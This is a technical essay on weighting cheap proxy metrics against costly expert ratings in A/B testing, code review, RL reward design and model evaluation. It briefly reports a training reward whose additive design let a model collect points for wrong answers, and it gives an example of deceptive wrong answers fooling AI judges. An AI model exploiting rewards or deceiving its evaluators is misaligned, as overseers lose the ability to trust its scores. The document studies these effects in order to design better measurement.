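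As *n* grows, the noise term disappears and leaves Σ_X⁻¹Γ. The north star is one of the two metrics, so Γ is a column of Σ_X, and the product gives the proxy a weight of 0 and the north star a weight of 1. A perfectly measured north star therefore satisfies the replacement condition. However, this result treats the north star as the target. If the north star has a systematic error, such as the experts' shared taste, the proxy may deserve some weight even in the largest experiment.

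#### Why a stricter threshold favours precise metrics

The factor 1 + *z*² multiplies the noise. It equals 1 when *z* is 0, 3.7 at the usual 5% threshold and 6.4 at a 1% threshold. The noise gets this extra weight because the launch threshold rises with the standard error. A noisy blend must show a very large effect to pass, so the company misses many good changes. Chou's expected return is the product of two terms. The first is proportional to the blend's correlation with the true effect on the north star, and the second falls as *z* and the noisy share of the blend's variance rise. A stricter threshold makes the second term matter more, so the best blend is somewhat less correlated with the north star but more precise.

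A team that tightens its significance threshold to be more careful may end up relying much more on a proxy such as clicks. With the settings of Chou's main simulation and 5,000 users per group, the formula puts 12% of the weight on the proxy at *z* = 0, 37% at the 5% threshold and 54% at the 1% threshold.

These percentages depend on each metric's units. In the simulation, true effects on the proxy have ten times the standard deviation of those on the north star, so even a small weight on the proxy can change the blend a lot.

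#### Simulations

Chou ran 1,000 simulations of 100 experiments each, in which the true effects on the two metrics correlate at 0.8 and the proxy is much less noisy relative to its effects. Choosing which changes to launch by the blend gave higher returns than using either metric alone at every size from 1,000 to 20,000 users per group. The table applies Chou's formulas to the same settings and shows returns as a percentage of what a company would gain by launching every change that truly helps and no others.

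| Users per group | Weight on proxy in the blend | Return, north star only | Return, proxy only | Return, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 17% | 73% | 73% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 46% | 79% | 81% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 77% | 80% | 87% |

At 1,000 users, the blend is almost identical to the proxy. At 20,000, the two metrics are about equally good and the blend is clearly better than either, as in the running example with four expert readings.

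Chou also simulated changes with no true effect on the north star and counted how many each rule would launch. The north-star rule launched the intended 5%. The proxy-only rule launched far more, and its false-positive rate rose with the size of the experiment. At a correlation of 0.8, many changes that do nothing for the north star still raise the proxy a little, and a larger experiment detects more of these small gains. With Chou's settings, the rate works out at about 28% with 1,000 users per group and 45% with 20,000. It approaches 50% as the experiment grows, because about half of such changes raise the proxy. The blend's false-positive rate lies between those of the other two rules and falls towards 5% as the weight moves to the north star.

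When the true effects on the proxy and the north star were only weakly correlated, the proxy-only rule also missed more of the changes that actually helped the north star than the north-star rule did, especially in larger experiments.

#### The Netflix application

The 15 Netflix tests had 50 treatment arms, each one version of a change. About 60% of the arms had a statistically significant effect on clicks and about 25% on plays. The best blend puts all the weight on clicks when each group has fewer than roughly 2 million users, and the weight on clicks falls to about 10% at 25 million.

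The range where plays get no weight must result from noise that the two metrics share. If the noise were independent, Chou's formula would always give the north star positive weight. But people who click more also tend to play more, so in a small experiment the plays figure largely repeats the noise in clicks and adds more of its own. Clicks are so much more sensitive than plays that a modest correlation in the noise is enough to push the weight on plays to zero. Chou's procedure then drops any metric whose weight is negative.

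The percentages are probably rough because they come from only 15 tests. The direction of the shift is more certain because it follows from the noise falling as *n* grows.

#### Many small experiments or a few large ones

A company with a fixed number of users has to decide how to divide them among experiments. Chou proves that the expected return per user falls as an experiment grows, for any fixed blend and for the best one, as long as the significance threshold *z* is between 1 and about 2.414 (a one-sided level of about 0.8%). A block of extra users large enough for a well-powered test is then better used in a new test than spread over existing ones. With a stricter threshold, the proof no longer applies, and the company may do better to enlarge its existing experiments.

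Enlarging an experiment adds less when the proxy is good. In the simulated setting, doubling an experiment from 5,000 to 10,000 users per group raises the expected return by about 4% for the best blend and 36% for the north star alone. Running a second experiment of 5,000 per group instead would double the return in both cases, but a company that has only the north star loses less by running fewer, larger tests. Chou therefore recommends running more, smaller experiments when the proxy is good. This assumes that the company has more ideas to test and that they are as good as the last ones, so a team that has already tried its best ideas should be slower to add tests.

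### Where the assumptions may fail

Chou's derivation assumes that true effects are normally distributed around zero. When Chou repeated the simulations with heavy-tailed effects, where very large effects are more common, the blend still gave the best returns. Heavy-tailed *errors* are a different problem, which gets worse as selection becomes stricter.

The weights also assume a linear relation between the metrics. The Netflix scatterplot shows no obvious bend, though 50 arms from 15 tests can rule out only a large one. The weights may still be usable if the relation is curved. Bibaut and colleagues show that if each change has a small effect and the curve is smooth, the fitted slope is approximately a weighted average of the slopes along the curve. Product changes usually have small effects, but if a training run moves a policy far from its starting point, the average slope may be wrong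 for where the policy ends up.

Perhaps the most demanding assumption, which Tripuraneni and colleagues also make, is that future experiments will resemble past ones. One response is to keep updating the weights. Kim and colleagues combined an existing forecast with two kinds of correction, and after each outcome they cut the weight of the forecasts that had done badly. Across 28 combinations of dataset and forecasting model, the combined forecast ranged from 0.15% less accurate than the original to 11.5% more accurate.

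Updating works reliably only if the outcome used for learning is the one that matters. Kim and colleagues also forecast electricity demand in seven European zones, where a provisional figure comes out quickly and a settled one months later. When they trained the corrections on the provisional figure, forecasts of the settled figure improved in only four zones. Training on the settled figure improved forecasts in all seven. The corrections trained on provisional data shared a bias that no set of non-negative weights adding up to one could remove. A developer who fits weights to quick reviews but cares about how the code holds up a year later faces the same risk.

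Finally, the weights depend on *S* keeping its variance of 0.5, which it may not do once a policy trains on the tests.

### Minimum standards instead of weights

Many developers require a minimum score on one signal and then judge by another, instead of blending the two. For instance, they send a reviewer only the patches that pass the tests. A high score on the second signal then can't make up for a low score on the first, as it could in a blend.

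If both signals measure the same target and the errors are normal, the best estimate of *V* is a weighted sum. Accepting the patches with the highest sums gives the highest average quality that any rule based on the two signals can achieve for the same number of patches. But minimum standards can save a great deal of expert time. The table shows the results for the running example when a developer accepts 100 of 1,000 patches and each reviewed patch gets four expert readings.

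| Rule | Mean true quality of accepted patches | Expert readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest test scores | 1.43 | 0 |
| Highest expert averages | 1.43 | 4,000 |
| Highest blend | 1.57 | 4,000 |
| Same minimum on both signals | 1.53 | about 750 |
| Best 188 on the tests, then highest blend | 1.55 | about 750 |

Requiring the same minimum on both signals gives up about 3% of the quality but avoids four fifths of the reviews, because patches that fail the tests never reach an expert. Blending the two scores for the patches that pass recovers about half of the loss. *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* describes the same trade-off in hiring, where composite scores often select better people but successive cutoffs save money on the later stages. The savings depend on the tests being reasonably accurate, since no expert will see a good patch that the tests wrongly fail.

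Hard cutoffs work poorly on a noisy signal. If a patch's true quality is one standard deviation above the minimum, a single expert reading will still fall below the minimum 24% of the time, compared with about 1% for the average of ten readings. A developer who wants a cutoff on expert review should apply it to an average.

The case for minimum standards is stronger when the signals measure *different* things. At Spotify, a team might test whether a change increases music listening without reducing podcast listening by more than a set margin. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, call a metric used the way podcast listening is here a guardrail. A single combined score is an alternative, but they point out that designing one takes long research and broad agreement, and that experimenters may find the results hard to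 interpret.

A harmful change must pass every guardrail to be accepted, so adding guardrails does not require a stricter significance level for each. But each added guardrail makes a harmless change more likely to be rejected. If each of five independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, all five will pass it only 33% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore plan experiments with higher power for each guardrail, which usually means more users.

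Companies also combine the two approaches. In a study of 123 Netflix tests, *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* examined a rule for launching the arm with the largest gain on a new blended metric if either that metric or the old one showed a significant gain. The estimated return was about 33% higher than under the old rule, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. A simpler rule that required significance on the new metric alone did about as well under cross-validation, so most of the improvement probably came from the new metric.

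In training, a weighted sum can also reward a model for wrong answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward that added points for a correct answer to points for grounding and subtracted penalties for cost and redundancy. Each part was scored independently, so the model earned the grounding points even when the answer was wrong. The weights may have been reasonable for ranking existing answers, but the policy also learned from them which points were easiest to get.

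One remedy is to make the secondary rewards depend on the main one. In *CONCUR* (2026), the main reward for code is the share of unit tests passed. If that share is below one half, it also caps the reward for keeping the response short, so a program that passes 30% of its tests can earn at most 0.3 for brevity. *FACES* (2026), on emotional-support conversations, caps the total reward at the lowest of three component scores. It warns that adding scores can let high scores on some components mask a poor response, while multiplying them can make training too sensitive to noise.

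A sharp cutoff suits a pass-or-fail main signal better than a graded one, because a small error in a graded score near the cutoff can switch a whole term of the reward on or off. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that when the main reward is simply right or wrong, multiplying it by a length factor is equivalent to applying the length term only to correct answers. The two methods differ when the main reward is a continuous score from a reward model. In that case, applying the length penalty only above a fixed score gave worse results and overly short responses, while multiplication controlled length and kept the task reward as high as in ordinary training.

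## When another costly measurement is worth its price

A developer who knows the best weights can use existing expert readings well, but must still decide whether to pay for another. Value-of-information theory, which dates largely from the 1960s, treats this as a separate decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* developed ways to apply utility and subjective probability to practical sampling problems. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, credit Raiffa and Schlaifer with posing the problem of choosing the best of several uncertain options this way, and Ronald Howard with the groundwork in decision theory.

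Information is valuable only if it might change a decision. If a developer would merge a patch whatever the next reviewer wrote, that review has no value for the merge decision, however accurate it is. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found an example in video question answering. When a simple vote among a model's candidate answers already did as well as any selection could, using a verifier did not help and sometimes made the results significantly worse.

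The expected value of perfect information is the average gain from knowing the truth before deciding, compared with deciding on current knowledge. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes it as an upper bound on what any survey or investigation is worth. The expected value of sample information is the average gain from a particular imperfect study. To calculate it, the analyst considers each result the study might give, finds the best decision after that result, averages the expected payoffs, and subtracts the expected payoff of the best decision available today. Subtracting the cost of the study gives what *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the expected net benefit of sampling, and the study is worth doing if this is positive.

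Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, applied the idea to a trial of three inhaler treatments for a lung disease. The cheapest treatment came out best in 80% of their resampled datasets. Because another treatment came out best in the other 20%, perfect information was still worth about $1,000 per patient when they valued a year of healthy life at $50,000.

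### The purchase decision in the running example

Suppose that merging a patch of quality *V* gains *V* and rejecting it gains nothing, so the developer merges every patch with an estimate above zero. If the errors are normal, the value of more readings is

value = *s*[φ(*x*) − *x*(1 − Φ(*x*))], with *x* = |current estimate| / *s*.

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the shift the new readings will cause in the estimate, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The formula gives the average distance the estimate will move past zero, counting that distance as 0 when the estimate does not cross. Wang and Powell give the same formula for a choice between two uncertain options, with the difference between the options' estimates in place of the current estimate.

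The test score leaves *V* with a variance of 1/3, and *k* expert readings would reduce this to 1/(3 + *k*/2). The estimate shifts by as much variance as the readings remove, so

*s*² = 1/3 − 1/(3 + *k*/2).

One reading gives *s* = 0.218 and four give *s* = 0.365. The table shows their value in standard deviations of patch quality.

| Estimate after the tests | One reading | Four readings | Perfect information |
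|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.087 | 0.146 | 0.230 |
| 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 0.000007 | 0.002 | 0.022 |

Another reading is worth the same at an estimate of −0.4 or −0.8 as at 0.4 or 0.8, because it can prevent the rejection of a good patch as well as the acceptance of a bad one.

Suppose each reading costs 0.01 standard deviations of quality, or $50 if one standard deviation is worth $5,000 to the project. At an estimate of 0, the fourth reading adds 0.013 and the fifth would add slightly less than 0.01, so the best batch size is four, with a net gain of 0.106. At an estimate of 0.8, no number of readings is worth the cost. Readings are worth buying only when the estimate is within about 0.32 of zero, which is true of only about 30% of patches.

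Buying four readings for every patch would add 0.031 per patch on average but cost 0.04, so it would lose money. Buying four only for patches within 0.31 of zero adds 0.025 and costs 0.012, averaged over all patches, which is about four fifths of the benefit for less than a third of the cost.

### More readings or more candidates

The developer could use four readings to read four patches once each or one patch four times. If every patch has an estimate of 0, reading four patches once each is worth 0.348 in total, and reading one patch four times is worth 0.146. If every estimate is 0.4, reading one patch four times is worth more, at 0.025 compared with 0.011.

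The reversal happens because one noisy reading can rarely move an estimate of 0.4 below zero, but the average of four sometimes can. Wang and Powell describe the resulting S-curve: the value of measuring an option rises slowly at first, then faster, then levels off. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* concludes that, as a result, when many options look identical, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure them all equally.

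Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that information may not have diminishing returns. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that this depends on how one measures the quantity of information, and that returns do diminish on one natural measure. But experts charge by the reading, so a developer with a review budget has to deal with the S-curve.

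When the aim is to compare two systems rather than to judge single patches, it is usually better to spread readings over more patches than to repeat them on the same ones. In the running example, with a total of *B* readings and *k* per patch, a system's average score has variance (*k* + 2)/*B*, which is smallest at one reading per patch. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found, with real ratings, that studies that rated each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

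Whether it is better to add items or ratings per item can depend on the metric. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more items were better for a metric that counts wins between two models, while more ratings per item were better for mean absolute error. Detecting a significant difference with mean absolute error took at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items.

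Candidates may cost money too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between generating answers and checking them. If the system submits a random answer from among those the verifier accepts, then for a given task

chance of success = (share of accepted answers that are correct) × (chance that the verifier accepts at least one).

Generating more candidates raises only the second factor, so the success rate levels off at the value of the first. Better checking can raise that limit, but it may take many checks. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) found that language-model verifiers usually needed at least 32 checks to do well. A stronger verifier reached similar accuracy with as little as a sixteenth of the computation, so improving the verifier may be more efficient than running more checks.

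Iyengar's method estimates the verifier's error rates from a small labelled pilot, then uses them to divide the budget for new tasks between candidates and verifications. It came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tried, including one that increases candidates faster than verifications as the budget grows, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

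### Buying one reading at a time

A developer who buys readings in stages can stop once the answer is clear. For a patch with an estimate of 0 and a price of 0.01 per reading, the developer could buy two readings instead of four, then two more only if the new estimate is within about 0.22 of zero. This takes 3.1 readings on average and has a value of 0.142, compared with 0.146 for buying all four at once. The net gain rises from 0.106 to 0.112. This small improvement may not justify the delay if reviewers take days to reply.

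The best-known rule for taking readings in stages is the knowledge gradient, which always selects the reading that would have the highest expected gain if it were the last. Wang and Powell note that this is optimal when only one reading remains, and for two options with any fixed number of readings. They prove that with more options it achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain, provided that returns diminish. In their simulations, no rule was best for every problem.

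When the developer is free to stop, considering only the value of the next reading can lead them to stop too early. At an estimate of 0.4 and a price of 0.005 per reading, one reading is worth 0.003, so the developer would buy none. But a batch of five is worth 0.031 and costs 0.025. The developer should compare the value of whole batches with their price before giving up on a patch.

Buying measurements in stages saves more when there are many candidates and most are clearly not the best. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) simulated this with about 290,000 human ratings from 37 translation competitions averaging 15 systems each. After five ratings per system, one of their methods chose the next system to rate with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. The resulting rankings had an average correlation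 of 0.951 with the final ones, on a measure that gives most weight to the top systems, compared with 0.924 when all systems were rated equally. A method that could look up the true ranking before each step also scored 0.951, so there was little room for improvement. The organisers of the 2026 competition adopted this kind of sampling for their live human evaluation.

Neither approach aims at certainty, which requires far more measurement. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, calculated how many labels it takes to prove which of several image classifiers has the more useful confidence scores. Identifying the exact winner took 68 to 91% of 10,000 labels. Identifying a classifier within a small tolerance of the best still took 50 to 67%. Most of those labels would not be worth collecting under a value-of-information test, since they only settle a choice between classifiers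 that are almost equally good.

### Spending expert labels where the cheap label is least certain

The error variances are known in the running example, but a developer labelling a new dataset won't have them. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) offers a method that does not need them. An AI model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. The user sets a maximum error, such as 5% of labels wrong, and a probability of staying below it, such as 95%.

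Experts first label a random sample. The method uses this sample to calculate an upper confidence bound on the total error from keeping all AI labels up to a given uncertainty. The cutoff is the lowest uncertainty at which this bound exceeds the permitted error. Experts then label every item at or above the cutoff, and items below it keep their AI labels.

The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are useless, because the random sample would reveal the errors and the method would send more items to experts. Good scores only reduce the number of expert labels needed. When the language model GPT-4o labeled the political slant of news articles, 38% of its labels were wrong, and the method saved 14% of the expert labels while keeping the error below 5%. For ImageNet, a large set of photographs, it saved 60%. A fixed cutoff was less dependable. On headlines about global warming, accepting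 every label with a stated uncertainty below 10% saved 63% of the expert labels but left 10% of all labels wrong.

The method treats the expert's label as the truth. In the running example, one expert reading is noisier than the test score, so such a guarantee would cover agreement with a particular reviewer, not with *V*. The method also controls the number of wrong labels rather than their consequences, so it sends an uncertain label to an expert even if no decision depends on it. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) addresses a different problem, estimating a system's average score, and derives the best rate of human rating for it.

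### What a reading shows about the proxy

So far we have valued each reading only by how much it improves the decision about one patch. A reading can also help with decisions about other patches, because it shows how far the test score was off, and their scores may have the same error. *The Value of Information in Portfolio Problems with Dependent Projects* makes this point generally: when projects are related, information about one is also information about the others.

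Suppose all patches that touch the database are better or worse than their test-based estimates by the same unknown amount *b*, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. An expert reads one such patch with an estimate of 0.8. The reading has almost no value for that patch, because the developer will merge it anyway. But the difference between the reading and the estimate is *b* plus noise of variance 1/3 + 2, so it is evidence about every later database patch. Using it to correct their estimates gains about 0.0008 per patch on average. If the reading costs 0.01, the total gain exceeds the cost after 13 later patches. Twenty readings of different database patches cost 0.2 and gain 0.0094 per later patch, so their gain exceeds their cost after 22. A project that expects a thousand more database patches should buy the twenty readings, as long as *b* stays the same.

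Candès and colleagues found a gain of this kind by correcting a model's uncertainty scores, since its stated confidence may be too high for some groups of items and too low for others. They grouped the news articles by the political leaning of their source, used a small set of expert labels to correct the scores in each group, and applied the corrections to the remaining articles. This raised the share of expert labels saved from 13.7% to 16.7%.

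A larger gain came from learning which of two models to trust. GPT-4o alone saved 14% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. Candès and colleagues saved 42% when they used expert-labelled articles to train a router that picked a model for each article, together with a new uncertainty score. The expert-labelled articles came from the same dataset as the rest, so the training carried over easily. It would help less with a new kind of article.

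This second source of value changes which patches an expert should read. A developer who sends experts only borderline patches will learn how the tests err on those patches, but not on patches with very high scores, where a large positive *S* is most likely. Some readings should therefore go to patches whose acceptance or rejection is already decided. If the same readings also supply training labels, the two uses have to share one budget.

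### When the calculation goes wrong

If the model of the errors is correct, more readings never lower the expected quality of a decision, because the developer gives each one the right weight, which may be zero. Their only downside is their price. If the model is wrong, the developer may buy too many readings or too few, or make worse decisions with the extra readings than without them.

The most common mistake is probably to treat readings as independent when they share errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper limits on the precision of dependent sources "tend to be remarkably low". In the earlier case, the experts share a taste with variance 0.25, and that taste makes up half the variance of the tests' error. At an estimate of 0, four readings are then worth 0.079 instead of 0.146. The developer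 expected more than 0.079 from a single reading, and even unlimited readings are worth only 0.146.

Modelling raters more realistically can raise the number needed per item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for how each rater behaves across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

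Extra readings can also do harm. Suppose half of all candidate answers are correct and each AI judge accepts a correct answer 80% of the time. A third of the wrong answers are deceptive, and each judge accepts these 70% of the time but never accepts the other wrong answers. With one judge, 77% of accepted answers are correct. A majority vote of very many judges accepts every correct answer and every deceptive one, so the share falls to 75%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers this share whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six judges out of eight, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

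Collecting measurements in stages has a similar weakness, because the candidates end up with different numbers of measurements. When Zouhar and colleagues presented easy items first and compared plain averages, the systems with the most ratings had also faced the hardest items. The rank-based method then scored 0.849, below the 0.873 achieved by giving every system the same number of ratings. Adjusting for the difficulty of each item raised the method's score to 0.903. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that annotators may become stricter as they see more and more good translations.

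The formula also assumes a normal distribution, and Lee and colleagues caution that it can mislead when that assumption fails. If bad patches are occasionally disastrous, a patch whose estimate looks good may still deserve a review. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that when a developer cannot put a definite probability on the errors, information can even have negative value, depending on the developer's attitude to ambiguity.

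Overconfidence in the proxy is especially hard to correct because it makes the expert readings that would expose it look worthless. Suppose the coding assistant starts writing a new kind of patch, and the variance of true quality around the test-based estimate is 1 instead of 1/3. At an estimate of 0.8, one reading is then worth 0.022, about twice its price. A developer who still assumes a variance of 1/3 will value the reading at 0.000007, buy none, and never discover the mistake. A sensible precaution is to send experts a small random sample of patches regardless of the formula's result.

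## Using a few costly ratings to correct many cheap ones in evaluation

A developer may want to know how good a coding assistant is overall, rather than whether to merge a particular patch. Tests can score thousands of its patches, while engineers may have time to read a hundred. Blending the average test score with the engineers' average rating would work poorly. If the tests overrate the assistant's patches by 0.3 on average, scoring more patches does not reduce that error, and it would still add about 0.17 to a blend that gives the tests the earlier weight of 0.571.

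Prediction-powered inference uses the engineers' ratings to measure how far off the tests are on average, then subtracts that error from the average test score. The result estimates the average rating engineers would have given if they had read every patch. The tests only make this estimate more precise, so biased tests may waste money but do not bias the estimate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes similar uses outside AI, such as correcting satellite-based estimates with a few field surveys.

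Without a correction, cheap ratings can rank systems in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a judge model that supplies the answer key for yes/no questions. If every evaluated model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others, the judge's scores exactly reverse the true ranking, because a model is marked wrong whenever it is right and the judge is not. With real models, a judge that was 79% accurate strongly distorted the order of the top ten on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A simulated judge that was only 60% accurate but made its mistakes at random kept the order almost intact.

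### The corrected average

Let *G* be the cheap rating of an item and *H* the costly one. The developer collects *G* for all items and *H* for a random fraction *p* of them. The estimate is the average over all items of

*G* + (*H* − *G*) × *ξ*/*p*,

where *ξ* is 1 if the item got a costly rating and 0 if not. Dividing by *p* lets each sampled correction stand for the 1/*p* items it represents. Since *ξ*/*p* averages 1, *G* cancels out in expectation and leaves the mean of *H*.

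For example, suppose 60% of 1,000 patches pass the tests. Engineers read 50 patches chosen at random, of which 64% pass, and accept 40%. The pass rate in this sample is 24 points higher than the acceptance rate, so the corrected estimate of the share engineers would accept across all 1,000 patches is 60 − 24 = 36%. This is lower than the 40% they accepted in the sample because the sample had a higher pass rate than the full set.

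To find the error variance, let *M* be the average squared difference between *H* and *G*. Squaring the expression above and averaging gives E[*G*²] + 2E[*G*(*H* − *G*)] + *M*/*p*. The first two terms equal E[*H*²] − *M*. Subtracting the squared mean of *H* and dividing by the number of items *T* gives

error variance = (Var(*H*) − *M* + *M*/*p*) / *T*.

A poor cheap rater makes *M* large, and the correction may then add more noise than it removes. In the running example, subtracting raw test scores does worse than using the expert readings alone if the tests' error variance exceeds 1. The usual remedy is to multiply *G* by a weight λ wherever it appears. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, and a λ of 0 ignores the cheap ratings. With the best λ and unlimited free cheap ratings, *n* costly ratings give an error variance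 of

(1 − ρ²) Var(*H*) / *n*,

where ρ is the correlation between the two ratings. In theory the cheap ratings can then never hurt. In practice the developer has to estimate λ, which adds noise if there are few costly ratings. The cheap ratings may also be good for some kinds of items and bad for others, and *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) suggests filtering out the bad ones.

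### How many items need a costly rating

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* works out the best *p* for a fixed budget. Rating more items with the cheap rater alone spreads the estimate over more items, but leaves less money for measuring the cheap rater's errors. Let *c* be the cost of a cheap rating divided by the cost of a costly one, and let *m* be *M*/Var(*H*). The best rate is

*p* = √(*c* × *m* / (1 − *m*)).

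Suppose a cheap rating costs 1% as much as a costly one and its squared error is 20% of the costly rating's variance. Then *p* = √(0.01 × 0.2/0.8) = 5%. With a budget for 1,000 costly ratings, the developer would buy about 16,700 cheap ratings and 833 costly ones. Substituting the best *p* into the error formula gives an error variance, relative to spending the whole budget on costly ratings, of

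(√*m* + √(*c*(1 − *m*)))²,

which is about 29% here. The mixture is as precise as roughly 3,500 costly ratings.

| Squared error of cheap rating, as share of Var(*H*) | Best *p*, cheap rating costs 1% | Relative error variance | Best *p*, cheap rating costs 10% | Relative error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 29% | 16% | 53% |
| 50% | 10% | 61% | 32% | 87% |
| 80% | 20% | 88% | 63% | 107% |

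In the last case, the developer would do better to drop the cheap rater. The published rule is to give every item a costly rating once *m* reaches 1/(1 + *c*), which is 99% if the cheap rating costs 1% and 91% if it costs 10%. But this rule assumes that the developer pays for a cheap rating on every item regardless. If the developer can skip the cheap rater entirely, solving the formula above for a relative variance of 1 shows that it is worth using only when

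*m* < ((1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*))².

That gives a limit of 96% at a cost of 1%, but only 67% at a cost of 10%. So the published rule is almost right for very cheap raters but too generous for moderately expensive ones, such as a large reasoning model standing in for a human.

The calculation also assumes an unlimited supply of items. The gain would be smaller on a benchmark with 500 tasks, which can't use 16,700 cheap ratings unless extra attempts at the same tasks count as new items.

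### Sending the hard items to the costly rater

If the cheap rater is more reliable on some items than on others, sampling every item at the same rate wastes costly ratings. The best policy is to send each item to the costly rater with probability *p* proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on it, and to send every item whose expected error is above some threshold. The square root appears because an item's contribution to the variance is proportional to 1/*p*, while its expected cost is proportional to *p*.

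Suppose, in the worked case, that the cheap rater's squared error still averages 20% of Var(*H*), but is 5% on four fifths of the items (the easy ones) and 80% on the rest (the hard ones). The best selection rates are 2.5% for easy items and 10% for hard ones, which reduce the relative error variance from 29% to 20%. But if half of the hard items look easy and get the 2.5% rate, the relative error variance is 27%, so most of the reduction is lost. The estimate is unbiased in both cases because every item has a known chance of selection.

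One experiment in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* estimated how often people prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. The costly rating was the majority of ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small model trained to predict those judgments. The researchers set the sampling rates using comparisons between other models. To reach a typical error of 0.05, active sampling needed about 40% of the budget that costly ratings alone would need. On only the items with the highest and lowest estimated uncertainty, it needed about 50%.

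These savings are large in relative terms but involve few ratings. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so 100 costly ratings are always enough to bring the typical error down to 0.05. When the researchers had to estimate the rates without related data, they first bought 200 costly ratings, twice that number. Learning a sampling policy is therefore worthwhile mainly when the developer needs a much more precise answer or can reuse results from earlier evaluations.

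Active sampling also did only slightly better than sampling at a fixed rate on the full Chatbot Arena data and on a question-answering dataset with human labels. A policy that knew the cheap rater's true errors often did much better, so the problem was in estimating which items were hard.

#### A simpler way to use the same scores

A developer can get much of the benefit without a correction formula. They can sort items into ten bins by cheap score, have people rate the same fraction of each bin, and average those ratings, weighting each bin by its size. The bins prevent the sample from containing too many high-scoring or low-scoring items, an imbalance that prediction-powered inference corrects afterwards.

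Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much complicated methods improve on binning. They used three datasets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems, and in the main comparisons they revealed human ratings for a quarter of the items. After binning, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00 to 5.27%. One active method beat plain random sampling for 18 of the 19 systems but beat the binned average for only four, so comparing an elaborate method with plain random sampling can make it look more useful than it is.

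Sampling some bins more heavily than others helped more in some datasets, but raised the error when the cheap scores indicated high confidence and people's ratings still varied. Liu and colleagues also tried learning the sampling rates from a small pilot. Moderating the learned rates improved the estimates for 17 of the 19 systems, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time. More precise estimates for each system did not always make it easier to pick the best one, because a ranking depends on the errors in the estimated differences between systems.

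### Several cheap raters

Developers can often choose among several automated raters, such as a small model, a large one and one that reasons at length. They can arrange them in a cascade, in which the cheapest rates a very large number of items, a better one rates fewer and corrects the cheapest, and people rate the fewest and correct the better one. With people's ratings *X*₁, the better model's *X*₂ and the cheapest model's *X*₃, the estimate is

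average of (*X*₁ − λ*X*₂) + average of (λ*X*₂ − λ′*X*₃) + average of λ′*X*₃,

where each average covers a separate and successively larger set of items. The terms for *X*₂ and *X*₃ cancel in expectation, so the estimate is unbiased whatever the two models' biases.

A cascade is not always the best arrangement. In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) allow any combination of raters to score an item. They choose how many items each combination scores, and how to weight the ratings, to minimize variance within the budget. They prove that if the covariances between the ratings are known, no other method, including nonlinear and biased ones, has a lower worst-case error. In practice they estimate the covariances from items that all the raters have scored.

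The method was tested with 250 fully labelled items in three settings: Chatbot Arena comparisons, checking mathematical solutions for errors, and checking the facts in biographies. It had a lower error than every simpler method at all budgets. At small budgets it relied mostly on the cheapest model, and as the budget grew it added the more expensive ones. In the Chatbot Arena test, Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated no better with human preferences than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, so using Pro as the only automated rater was never the best choice.

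In the mathematics test, one model served as four cheap raters by stopping its reasoning after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words. Longer reasoning made its ratings more accurate but generally did not reduce their bias, so human labels were still needed to remove it.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

The worked case assumed a very good cheap rater. If the developer has already calibrated its scores, a squared error of 20% means a correlation of 0.89 with the costly rating. Dorner and colleagues show that a correlation this high is impossible when each output is either right or wrong and the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated model's outputs. The squared correlation, ρ², is then at most 0.5, so the judge can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives.

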